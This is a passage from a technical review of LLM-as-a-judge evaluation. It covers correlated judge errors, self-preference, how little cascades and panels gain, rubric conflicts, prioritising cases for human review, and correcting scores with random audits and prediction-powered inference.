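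*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using more than 350 models from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On HELM, the smaller leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the larger leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. A tempting wrong option would produce some of this agreement between any two test-takers.

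Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the study accounted for company and architecture. Using a judge from a different company therefore reduces shared mistakes but does not eliminate them.

They then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The resulting error in a model's score is easy to derive. The key wrongly rewards the model when both give the same wrong answer, and wrongly penalises it when the model is right and the judge is wrong:

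judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

Suppose a judge answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and marks a model's answer correct whenever it matches its own. A weaker model is right on 600 questions, including 40 that the judge gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 96 others. Its judged score is 600 − 40 + 96 = 656. A stronger model is right on 900, including 140 that the judge gets wrong, and shares 36 wrong answers with the judge, so its judged score is 900 − 140 + 36 = 796. The judged gap between the models is 14 percentage points, although the true gap is 30.

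Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real models. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Using the judge's own answers as the key is cruder than normal LLM judging, in which the judge reads the model's answer and may notice a flaw in it. But a judge that cannot solve a problem is also less likely to notice the flaw.

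Judges do better with a reference answer because they no longer have to solve the problem themselves. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models, the class of judge that includes JEV. With reference answers, JEV's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, and ten other decision models also scored above 90%. However, GPT-5.6 wrote the references. A mistake in a reference would mislead every judge that received it, so model-written references can replace the judges' separate errors with shared ones.

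### Self-preference

Self-preference is the tendency of a judge to score its own outputs higher than equally good outputs from other models. It is hard to measure because a judge may also score its own outputs higher because they are better.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how large this confusion can be. They studied a judge's extra support for other models from its own family, a bias closely related to self-preference. Judges from four families of open-weight models (which anyone can download) compared answers from the same four families. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

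The obvious test compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. On that test, the Qwen judge looked heavily biased, with a difference of 16 percentage points, while the Yi judge showed no bias. But Qwen models gave the best answers in the study and Yi models the worst. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the graded family fixed and compared the judges:

family preference = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other three judges

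Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges thus favored their own family's answers by 7.6 points. The preference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

The effect also held when checked against blind human labels on a subset of the comparisons, though the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled. The judges were not very reliable either. More than half of the comparisons changed winner when the answers appeared in the opposite order, so Awuni and colleagues had to average the two orders. The size of the effect may therefore differ for current judges.

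Familiarity is a plausible cause of the judges' preference for their own model family. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment in a text, and on average these judges gave text from their own family about twice the probability they gave to other text. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. Familiarity would explain how a judge can favour its own family without identifying which model wrote the answer, though this result does not prove causation.

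*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar effect in medical evaluation. Each judge ranked its own answer higher than a panel of outside judges did, even when the answers were anonymous. Removing the rubric did not weaken this preference. Revealing the models' names reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding names, the simplest safeguard, would not have reduced the preference in this study.

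Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had models make selections instead of writing text, so the judges had no writing style to respond to. When authorship was hidden, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after they controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judge. The bias returned when labels were added, as judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

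These results are consistent with each other if self-preference has two sources, familiar text and an explicit claim of authorship. Hiding authorship removes only the second. A developer can estimate the remaining bias by having several unrelated judges score the same outputs and checking whether the suspect judge scores outputs from its own model family unusually high compared with the other judges. This comparison will miss a preference that all the judges share.

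### A second judge that repeats the first judge's errors

Correlated errors also limit how much escalation to a stronger model can achieve. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with JEV and three inexpensive LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts on 5,003 pairs of an output and a rubric criterion, all with human labels. Most criteria had several ordered levels, such as 1 to 5.

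Rao and Callison-Burch took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with such levels. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 of them (96.0%) matched JEV's wrong answer.

Some repetition would occur by chance, particularly because these judges tend to be harsher than people. To estimate how much, Rao and Callison-Burch counted how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong answer on other outputs with the same criterion and human label, which was 50.3% of the time. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated JEV's answer 94.8% of the time, so paying for a better model hardly helped.

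Part of the overlap may come from debatable labels. In the sets with several human raters, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed with each other. When two judges contradict the label in such a case, both may have graded the output correctly.

The pattern found with JEV also held for Perplexity's Decider, another decision model. The LLM judges repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

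Rao and Callison-Burch then simulated cascades from JEV to an LLM judge. No cascade that used the inexpensive judges beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen on the test cases. A cascade can be more accurate than its second judge only if the first judge keeps and correctly grades some cases that the second would have got wrong. The best cascade for each of the seven sets had at most 14 such cases.

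The main benefit of the cascade from JEV to GPT-6 in the previous section was also its lower cost. It gained only 0.9 points over a judge that was not the most accurate available. When Li and colleagues used the more accurate GPT-5.6 Sol as the second stage, the cascade scored 91.2%, compared with 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol alone. In both studies, cascades saved money but added little accuracy.

The two studies still differ in how many errors the second judge corrected, and the tasks and labels probably account for much of the difference. Many of Li and colleagues' pairs have an answer that a model can establish by working through the mathematics, code or logic. GPT-6 does this better than JEV, and it corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench. Rao and Callison-Burch's labels are mostly human ratings, averaged and rounded to the nearest level. If the raters followed conventions that the rubric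 does not state, a judge cannot recover them by reasoning about the output. The repetition rate was indeed still 97.2% when the LLM judges ran at high reasoning effort.

The fallback models also differed. GPT-6 is OpenAI's flagship, and Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test a model at that level. A flagship might have corrected more of JEV's rubric errors, but moving up one tier had only a small effect, so there is little reason to expect a large improvement.

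Even GPT-6's errors were not independent of JEV's. Of the 350 JudgeBench pairs, JEV got 75 wrong and GPT-6 got 24 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would have shared about five, but they shared 15. Across three benchmarks, JEV had complete confidence in 2,332 verdicts, about 50 of which were wrong. GPT-6 and JEV were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332. Some of the 50 apparent errors probably come from faulty labels, but the pattern matches what Rao and Callison-Burch found for confident errors.

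Subramanian later tested cascades in which decision models escalated some cases to Claude Opus 5.5, another flagship model. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which answer follows an instruction, the cascade matched Opus's 91.7% accuracy while escalating 17% of cases. On JudgeBench, it reached 92.3% while escalating 60%, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone. The cascade again matched the strong second judge on easier material at a lower cost, but did not surpass it.

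Overall accuracy is therefore an incomplete guide for a developer choosing a second judge. The developer can also use labelled cases to measure how many of the first judge's errors the second one corrects, especially among the cases the threshold would escalate.

### The effective number of votes

A developer can take the majority verdict of a panel of judges instead of passing a case from one judge to the next. Individual judges' mistakes should then cancel out, but how much they do depends on how correlated the judges' errors are.

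Suppose the errors of *n* judges all have variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent errors, the average over *m* judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally stable:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges count as nine if *r* is 0 and as one if *r* is 1. For any *r* above 0, the effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many the developer adds.

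Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and the majority label counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding judges with the same average correlation could raise that to at most 2.6.

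All nine judges were wrong on 51 sentence pairs, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. They all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). A developer who sends only split decisions to people would have missed these 29 mistakes.

Difficult items could make judges fail together even if they reasoned differently. Kohli checked this by simulating independent judges with the same error rates at each of three levels of difficulty. The real panel scored 22 points lower than the simulated one, and shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. But the levels reflected how much people disagreed, so they may not capture what makes an item hard for a language model. The human majority is also a debatable standard for ambiguous sentences. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the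 panel had 2.67 effective votes, slightly more than on the full set but still far below nine.

Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456. Mixing judges from different developers helped little. The two most similar judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.603.

Newer judges are more accurate but can be even more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared small open-weight models with frontier models from several companies on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2. The table shows three of their panels alongside Kohli's results.

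| Panel and material | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven developers, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Same panel, first version of RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% |
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

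The three frontier models in the fourth row come from different companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. But all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Adding weaker models to frontier ones increased the effective number of votes, but the trio of frontier models still had the most accurate majority vote on this material. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel beat the trio, 71.3% to 68.0%. A developer can't tell from the effective number of votes which panel will be most accurate, because it measures redundancy, and many different mistakes can be worse than a few shared ones.

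Panels should therefore be compared with their best single judge. In the study by Kohli, that judge scored 71.8% on the main set of sentence pairs, practically the same as the panel, and 95.5% on RewardBench, nearly three points better than the panel. However, identifying the best judge requires correct labels, and panels sometimes win. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, used a panel of 21 judge configurations that amounted to about 2.6 effective votes but still outperformed each of its members. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family was more useful than adding another prompt for the same one.

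Counting correlated votes as separate evidence can also make a small difference between two systems look conclusive. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 comparisons, each with ten votes. On one type of task, a statistical test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the draws. A test that treated each comparison as one observation found one in 52%. The two tests hardly ever differed on mathematics, so the size of the problem depends on the type of task. The safer test needs no additional votes.

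### Why averaging cannot remove a common error

Some judges return a score on a scale, and a developer can average those scores instead of counting votes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the error of each judge into two parts, a common error *c* that all judges make on an output and an individual error *u*. If the parts are independent, then for *J* judges

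variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Averaging the scores of more judges shrinks the part of the error variance that comes from their individual errors, but not the part that comes from their common error. If each part is 1 for a single judge, the total error variance is 2 with one judge, 1.1 with ten and 1.01 with a hundred. The common error also does not affect disagreement, measured here as the variance of the judges' scores around their average, so judges can agree closely while all of them are wrong.

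No analysis of the scores alone can distinguish a bias that all the judges share from a real difference in quality. If every judge gives long answers one point too many, the scores look exactly as they would if long answers were one point better and the judges had no such bias. Afrin and Shihab prove that this ambiguity holds in general. Resolving it requires information from outside the panel or an assumption about the judges' errors.

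The common error does more damage when a developer uses the scores to select outputs. If a system generates *K* answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest average score, it tends to keep an answer that the judges overrate. Under standard assumptions about the errors, and leaving aside any constant offset in the scores, the expected overstatement is at most

√(2v × ln K)

where *v* is the variance of the average error. With ten judges and a *v* of 1.1, as in the example above, the limit rises from 1.7 points for 4 answers to 3.0 for 64. If the judges had no common error, *v* would be 0.1 and the limit for 64 answers only 0.9. The formula gives an upper limit and not a forecast, but it shows why a panel that is adequate for reporting an average can be a poor guide for picking winners.

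The outside information can come from human labels or from an exact test, such as running a program. Both have errors, and a wrong label makes every judge that gave the right answer look mistaken at once. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the labels looks exactly like an error the judges share, so some of the correlation in the studies above may come from errors in the labels. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of their labels at random, the average correlation among their ten small judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. Occasional random mistakes therefore seem to matter little, though systematic ones could matter more.

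Afrin and Shihab propose measuring the judges' errors against two separate sources of labels and using only the variation that appears in both measurements, which removes random mistakes in either source. The method works if the two sources err independently of each other and of the judges. This is more plausible for an exact test paired with a separate judge than for two similar language models. Human labels meet the condition only where people do not share the judges' biases.

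## Choosing cases by disagreement, unclear rubrics and the value of review

A developer can look for doubtful scores without relying on the grader's stated confidence. They can show a judge the same two answers in reverse order, compare the verdicts of several judges, or test whether the rubric settles the case. Together these checks can flag more cases than people have time to review, so the developer also needs a way to decide which to review first.

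### Verdicts that change with the order of the answers

When an LLM judge compares two answers, the developer can run the comparison again with the order reversed. If the judge prefers the same answer both times, the verdict stands. If its preference flips, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) advises developers to record a tie or send the case to a person.

If one answer really is better, a flip proves that one of the two verdicts is wrong, but a stable verdict can still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench. Their first verdict matched the reference on 47% to 51% of the pairs where the verdict flipped, and on 60% to 69% of the pairs where it did not. At least three in ten stable verdicts were therefore wrong, and checking for flips misses all of them.

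Suppose a judge flips on 400 of 1,000 pairs, and its first verdict is right on 49% of those and 65% of the rest. Reviewers who checked the 400 flips would find 204 of the judge's 414 errors, compared with about 166 if they checked a random sample of 400.

The number of flips also varies greatly between judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of 1,120 sampled pairs, and the small Llama3-8B on 76.2%. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three judges on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, and counted 142 order-dependent results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 908 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. In 794 of those 908, Claude chose whichever summary came second. A bias this regular is a reason to change the judge or its prompt before sending the flips to reviewers.

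Some flips come from the way the evaluation software reads the verdict. To save money, it may read only the judge's first token (a word or word fragment) and take that as the verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which the judge did not commit to a verdict at the start of its reply. Reversing the order of the answers flipped 89.7% of the verdicts read from the first token, but only 47.5% of those read from the full reply. Reading only the first token would nearly double the number of these pairs sent for review.

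*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdicts can also change between identical runs, most often when the two answers are nearly equal in quality. To separate this random variation from an effect of order, a developer also has to repeat the comparison in the original order.

Recording every flip as a tie avoids human review but throws away correct verdicts. On LLMBar's adversarial comparisons, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this rule lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points. A better prompt reduced the number of flips, leaving fewer cases to record as ties or pass to a person.

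### Disagreement within a panel

A developer who uses several judges can escalate the cases on which they disagree. Commey gives sample code for a panel of three that flags a case for human review when the share of judges behind the winning verdict is below 0.67. Two out of three is 0.667, so the code flags every split. A small panel can split in only a few ways, so changing the threshold has only a few distinct effects. At 0.66, for example, a two-to-one split would pass, and the code would flag a case only if one judge chose the first answer, one chose the second and one called a tie.

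Panel disagreement cannot reveal errors that all the judges share, and these can be most of the errors on subjective criteria. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this at the online retailer Wayfair, on product photographs rather than AI outputs. Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one with extended reasoning and one without, checked each photograph against 11 rules.

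One rule requires the product to be the main focus of the photograph. The direct version was wrong about this rule on 31.9% of the photographs, the reasoning version on 20.6%, and both on 17.4%. A disagreement check would flag the 17.7% of photographs on which only one version was wrong, but it would catch only about 16% of the reasoning version's errors. On six objective rules, such as the ban on added text, the two versions were never both wrong on the same photograph.

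Lyu and colleagues responded by training a small model on 6,550 labelled photographs to predict when both versions would fail. The system sends a photograph to a person if a double failure looks likely, or if neither version looks likely to be right. It sent 305 of 1,405 new photographs to people. Both versions had failed on about 155 of those and on about 139 of the 1,100 it didn't send, so reviewing 22% of the photographs covered roughly half of the double failures.

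The new system had little advantage over a simple confidence threshold. Its final accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.0% for the threshold, but it also sent more photographs to people (21.7% compared with 20.0%), and the calculation counts every reviewed photograph as correct. The clearer benefit was that the reasoning model cost less to run.

### Rubrics that leave the winner open

Judges can also agree on a winner that the rubric does not support. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to get to campus. Answer A describes walking and taking the bus, and mentions cost. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria: naming two options, mentioning cost, choosing one option and using at most 12 words. A meets the first two and B the last two.

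If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, B wins by the same margin. The rubric allows both weightings, so a judge that names a winner has added its own value judgement. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion when the judge does not state that value judgement.

The check for such cases compares the scores on each criterion under every weighting the rubric allows. Let *x* be the difference between A and B on a criterion, positive if A is better, and *w* the weight of that criterion:

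lowest gap = min over allowed weightings of Σ w × x

highest gap = max over allowed weightings of Σ w × x

A wins if the lowest gap is above zero, and B wins if the highest gap is below zero. Otherwise the rubric supports no strict winner and the check flags the case, as in the campus example, where the gap runs from −0.40 to +0.40. If a rubric gives no weights, a cautious rule is to name a winner only when one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

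Pan and colleagues tested whether judges follow that rule. They gave six open-weight models, with reasoning switched off, the exact results on five criteria, so the models did not have to assess any text. The prompt prohibited counting which answer won more criteria and required the label "underdetermined" for every conflict. All six were right on every case without a conflict, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts.

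Reversing the order exposed only some of these errors. In 577 instances, a model chose the same unsupported winner both times, so an order check would have accepted the result. In every one of these instances, the model chose the answer that won on more criteria.

Reasoning nearly eliminated rule-breaking when the criterion results and the rule were both explicit. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements. But reasoning cannot supply weights that the rubric omits. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol assessed raw answers without a rule for conflicts, it named a winner in 176 of 400 judgements on conflicting pairs, compared with none when it had the explicit rule. In 119 of those 176 judgements, it stated no assumption that would justify the choice.

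The check also depends on correct scores for each criterion. Pan and colleagues selected 23 pairs from MultiPref, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, on which four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol, again with the explicit rule, named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements. It applied the rule correctly every time, but in those 16 its own scores showed no conflict, so nothing would have triggered a review.

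Even human scores can mislead when used to predict someone else's choice. On 2,707 MultiPref comparisons, Pan and colleagues applied the rule to each rater's own criterion scores, and the result contradicted that rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time. When they used the average scores of three other raters instead, the figure rose to 28.8%. A reviewer who settles a rubric conflict may likewise be expressing a personal preference that other reviewers do not share.

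### Reviewing rubric conflicts on a fixed budget

A developer can settle some conflicts in advance by narrowing the allowed weights. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, in which people compared AI systems on four criteria and chose an overall winner. The cautious rule settled 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons and contradicted 0.9% of the overall choices, excluding ties. Requiring each weight to be between 0.20 and 0.40 settled another 2.5% of the comparisons, but contradicted 3.9% of the overall choices in those comparisons.

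A developer can also choose the range of weights according to which conflicts it wants people to decide. Pan and colleagues tested a version that allowed a weight of up to 0.55 for the trust, ethics and safety criterion. This version left undecided all 238 cases in which that criterion favoured one answer and the other three criteria favoured the other answer.

They then compared ways to choose cases for a limited number of reviews. They started with 26,710 verdicts that used equal weights, 487 of which were the opposite of the person's overall choice. With weights between 0.20 and 0.40, the rubric left 2,222 of the 26,710 cases (8.3%) undecided. The table shows the share of the 487 errors that each method would send to a reviewer.

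| Cases reviewed first | 1% reviewed | 8.3% reviewed | 20% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0% | 8.3% | 20.0% |
| Smallest difference in total score | 3.2% | 26.7% | 64.1% |
| Undecided with weights of 0.20 to 0.40 | 6.5% | 54.0% | 59.9% |
| Any conflict between criteria, smallest difference first | 6.5% | 54.0% | 74.2% |
| Error risk predicted from earlier verdicts | 13.1% | 53.8% | 76.3% |

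At the 8.3% budget, the rubric check found as many errors as a statistical model trained on 18,674 earlier verdicts, and it needed no record of past errors. Using the size of the score difference worked less well because it doesn't show whether the criteria conflict. An answer that is better on one criterion and equal on the rest leads by the same amount as one that is better on two criteria and worse on one, but the criteria conflict only in the second case.

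The rubric check was weaker at the 1% budget because it does not rank the cases it flags. At the 20% budget, it flagged too few cases to fill the queue, so the remaining places were filled at random. If naming a winner counted as an error whenever the person saw a tie, the rubric check also did worse than the trained model, finding 23.7% of errors at the 8.3% budget compared with the model's 32.5%. The scores in this comparison came from people, not LLM judges, and Pan and colleagues measured which errors reached the queue, not whether reviewers corrected them.

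### Ranking by the value of a review

Finding an error is useful only if the review can do something about it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, therefore rank cases by

review value = (r × c × h) / q

where *r* is the estimated chance of an error, *c* is how readily a reviewer could correct it, *h* is its impact and *q* is the cost of the review. They calculate *c* by multiplying two scores between 0 and 1, one for whether the evidence shows what needs correcting and one for how clear the correction is.

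The invented cases below show how the likeliest error can be the worst use of a reviewer.

| Case | r | c | h | q (hours) | Review value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: comparison of essays, rubric without weights | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.16 |
| B: numerical answer, source table available | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| C: medical advice, clear guideline available | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.44 |

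If a reviewer has one hour and starts with the case most likely to be wrong, they spend the whole hour on case A, for an expected benefit of 0.8 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.16. Reviewing cases B and C instead takes 45 minutes and gives an expected benefit of 0.40 + 0.72 = 1.12.

The result depends heavily on *c*. If a reviewer could always settle case A, its review value would be 1.60, the same as B's, and spending the whole hour on A would yield 1.60, more than B and C combined. Sorting by the formula is only an approximation when reviews differ in length, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, because the highest-ranked cases may not fill the available time well.

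The test of the formula used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half of the answers contained a deliberate error, and a reviewer could check 144 of the 720, or 20%. Both rankings used the same estimate of risk, and every review had the same cost.

| | Ranked by chance of error | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among the 144 reviewed | 142 | 144 |
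| Repairable errors among them | 43 | 102 |
| Wrong answers left after repairs | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Total impact of errors left unreviewed | 54.9% | 66.8% |

Both rankings filled almost the whole queue with wrong answers. Ranking by review value more than doubled the number that could be repaired, but it left more serious errors unreviewed. It selected nearly all the altered numbers, which had the lowest impact score, and none of the claims that overstated the scope of the evidence.

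This advantage rests on values that Park and colleagues set by hand for each type of error. They gave altered numbers a *c* of 1.00 and overstated scope a *c* of 0.09. In the test, they counted every altered number as repairable and no claim with overstated scope as repairable, so the ranking and the measure of success relied on similar assumptions. No human reviewers took part to test those assumptions.

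Park and colleagues tested other values of *c*. When they raised both components by 0.2, ranking by review value lost its advantage, leaving 88.8% of wrong answers after repairs compared with 88.1% for ranking by risk. When they changed the values randomly by up to 0.2 in either direction, ranking by review value still did better in 94.3% of trials. A developer would need records of past reviews to estimate *c*, including how often a reviewer reached a clear decision and how long it took.

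A case with a low *c* can also be worth reviewing. The test gave no credit for withholding a doubtful answer. In an AI evaluation, a reviewer who cannot settle a score may still discover that the rubric needs rewriting, and rewriting it could affect many other scores.

### A grading cascade on 153 data-analysis tasks

In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) followed cases through a complete cascade of graders, from a simple program to a person. They graded LAMBDA, an AI agent for data analysis, on 153 questions that each had one correct number. LAMBDA's outputs mixed code, tables and commentary, so the graders first had to find the answer in them.

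A program extracted likely numbers from the output and passed the task if the closest was within 2% of the reference. It sent every failure to an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which read the full output and allowed a difference of 3%. Finally, a person checked all 153 transcripts, including those the automated graders had passed.

| Grader | Tasks received | Correct answers found | Apparent failures left | Correct answers still among them |
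|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 153 | 62 | 91 | 10 |
| LLM judge | 91 | 8 | 83 | 2 |
| Person, on the remaining failures | 83 | 2 | 81 | 0 |

Ten of the 91 apparent agent failures after the first stage were grading failures. In one, LAMBDA correctly calculated a probability of 0.61, but the grading program picked out the number 2 from the code that rounded the result. The LLM judge found the right answer.

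A cruder program that took the last number in the output would have passed only 19 tasks. It would have failed the other 134, 53 of them (40%) because of grading errors. Improving the program therefore prevented far more false failures than a person later corrected.

If Zheng and Hsu's system found no answer or too many candidate numbers in an output, it also asked the agent, LAMBDA, to state a single number before grading. This happened on 98 tasks and produced a gradable answer on 94. In 78 of those 94, even the LLM judge had found no answer in the earlier output that matched the reference. A request for clarification can therefore replace many human reviews, although the agent sometimes used the extra turn to do more of the analysis.

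The cascade escalated only failures, so it could not have caught a false pass on its own. The full human check found no false passes among the 70 automated passes, but the true rate of false passes could still be about 4%. One annotator did all the checking and could see the automated grades during an initial look at short excerpts, which may have influenced the labels.

The annotator read transcripts of the final 83 failures and corrected two scores, or about one for every 42 transcripts. Some of the remaining 81 failures may also be open to dispute. On one task, LAMBDA reported a p-value (a measure of statistical evidence) of 0.006 instead of the reference value of 0.012, because it tested for a difference in one direction while the reference allowed for both. Zheng and Hsu consider the agent's choice defensible, but the task remained a failure because the grading rule compared only the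 final number.

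## Random human audits and correcting the overall score

Zheng and Hsu had a person check every output, which few developers can afford. Developers can instead have people grade a random sample and use those grades to correct the overall score. The correction also accounts for errors in outputs that nobody has read.

### Errors that give no warning

If every judge wrongly passes a case with high confidence, the error triggers neither escalation nor an appeal. An audit samples cases at random, so it is as likely to include this error as any other case.

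A random audit of 450 out of 10,000 outputs gives each one a 4.5% chance of selection. If a flaw in the grader affects 100 outputs, the audit has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the flaw affects only 10, the chance falls to 37%. If the audit finds no errors of a particular kind, up to about 65 of the 10,000 outputs could still contain one, at 95% confidence.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

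A team that already reviews escalated cases still needs a random audit. Escalation selects cases because they look doubtful, so the reversal rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the first score changes, depends on the selection rule as well as on the grader.

The JEV cascade described earlier shows how misleading this can be. Between RewardBench and the harder live test, JEV's error rate more than tripled, from about 7% to 24%. But with reviewers who made no mistakes, the reversal rate on escalated pairs would have risen only from about 24% to 30%.

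Appeals can make the overall score less accurate even when every ruling is correct. In the running example of 10,000 outputs, the true pass rate is about 47.1% and the judge's score is 50%. If people successfully appealed all 200 false fails but nobody contested the false passes, the score would rise to 52%.

### The simplest correction

For any set of outputs, the average human score equals the average grader score plus the average difference between the two. The developer knows the grader's average exactly, because the grader scored everything. Only the difference is unknown, and a random audit can estimate it:

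corrected score = mean of grader scores over all cases + mean of (human − grader) over audited cases

The audit in the running example covers 450 outputs, half of them passes and half fails, like the full set. The difference (human grade minus automated grade) is −1 for each of the 22 false passes, +1 for each of the 9 false fails and 0 for the other 419 outputs. The mean is −13/450, or −2.9 percentage points, so the corrected score is 50% − 2.9% = 47.1%.

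The uncertainty comes from the audited differences. If *s* is their standard deviation and *m* the number of audited cases, the 95% interval is

corrected score ± 1.96 × s/√m

Here *s* is 0.261, which gives a margin of 2.4 points and an interval from 44.7% to 49.5%. The judge's 50% lies just outside this interval, so the audit is large enough to show that the judge's score is too high, but the size of the error remains quite uncertain. This interval describes only the 10,000 outputs. If they are a sample of what the system might produce, the developer must add the sampling error of the judge's own average, which widens the interval slightly, to between 44.5% and 49.7%.

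People passed 212 of the 450 audited outputs, which is also 47.1%. But without the judge's scores, the interval would run from 42.5% to 51.7%, almost twice as wide. Matching the corrected interval's width with human labels alone would take roughly 1,500 labels.

This correction is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023 that combines many automated predictions with a few trusted labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the corrected score is unbiased for any audit size and any quality of grader, meaning that over many repeated audits it would average out to the score people would give.

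A poor grader can still make the estimate less precise. If the grader tossed a coin for each output and people passed half of them, the differences would vary twice as much as the human scores do, and the developer would need twice as many labels as with no grader at all. A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the grader a weight λ:

score(λ) = mean human score in the audit + λ × (mean grader score over all cases − mean grader score in the audit)

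Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader's scores. The best value depends on how closely those scores track the human ones. In the running example it is about 0.86, but using it would narrow the margin only from 2.4 to 2.3 points.

The same idea works for statistics other than an average pass rate, as long as the audit matches how the score is calculated. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search rankings, where people label single documents but the metric is calculated for a whole query. LongDS-Bench has a similar complication. Errors may cluster within its linked requests, so an interval that treats all 450 answers as independent may be too narrow.

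### Comparing systems

A developer usually wants to know which of two systems is better, and the same grader can be too generous to one and too harsh to the other. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that passes 30% of bad outputs and fails 10% of good ones. If a system's true pass rate is θ, the judge will on average report

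0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

This overstates the pass rate of every system whose true rate is below 75% and understates it for every system above that. It also shrinks a true gap of 10 points between two systems to 6.

Lee and colleagues correct the score by solving this relation for the true rate, a method known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true pass rate = (reported rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

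where *a* is the share of bad outputs that the judge passes and *b* the share of good outputs that it fails. In the running example *a* is 9.2% and *b* is 4.2%, and the formula again gives 47.1%.

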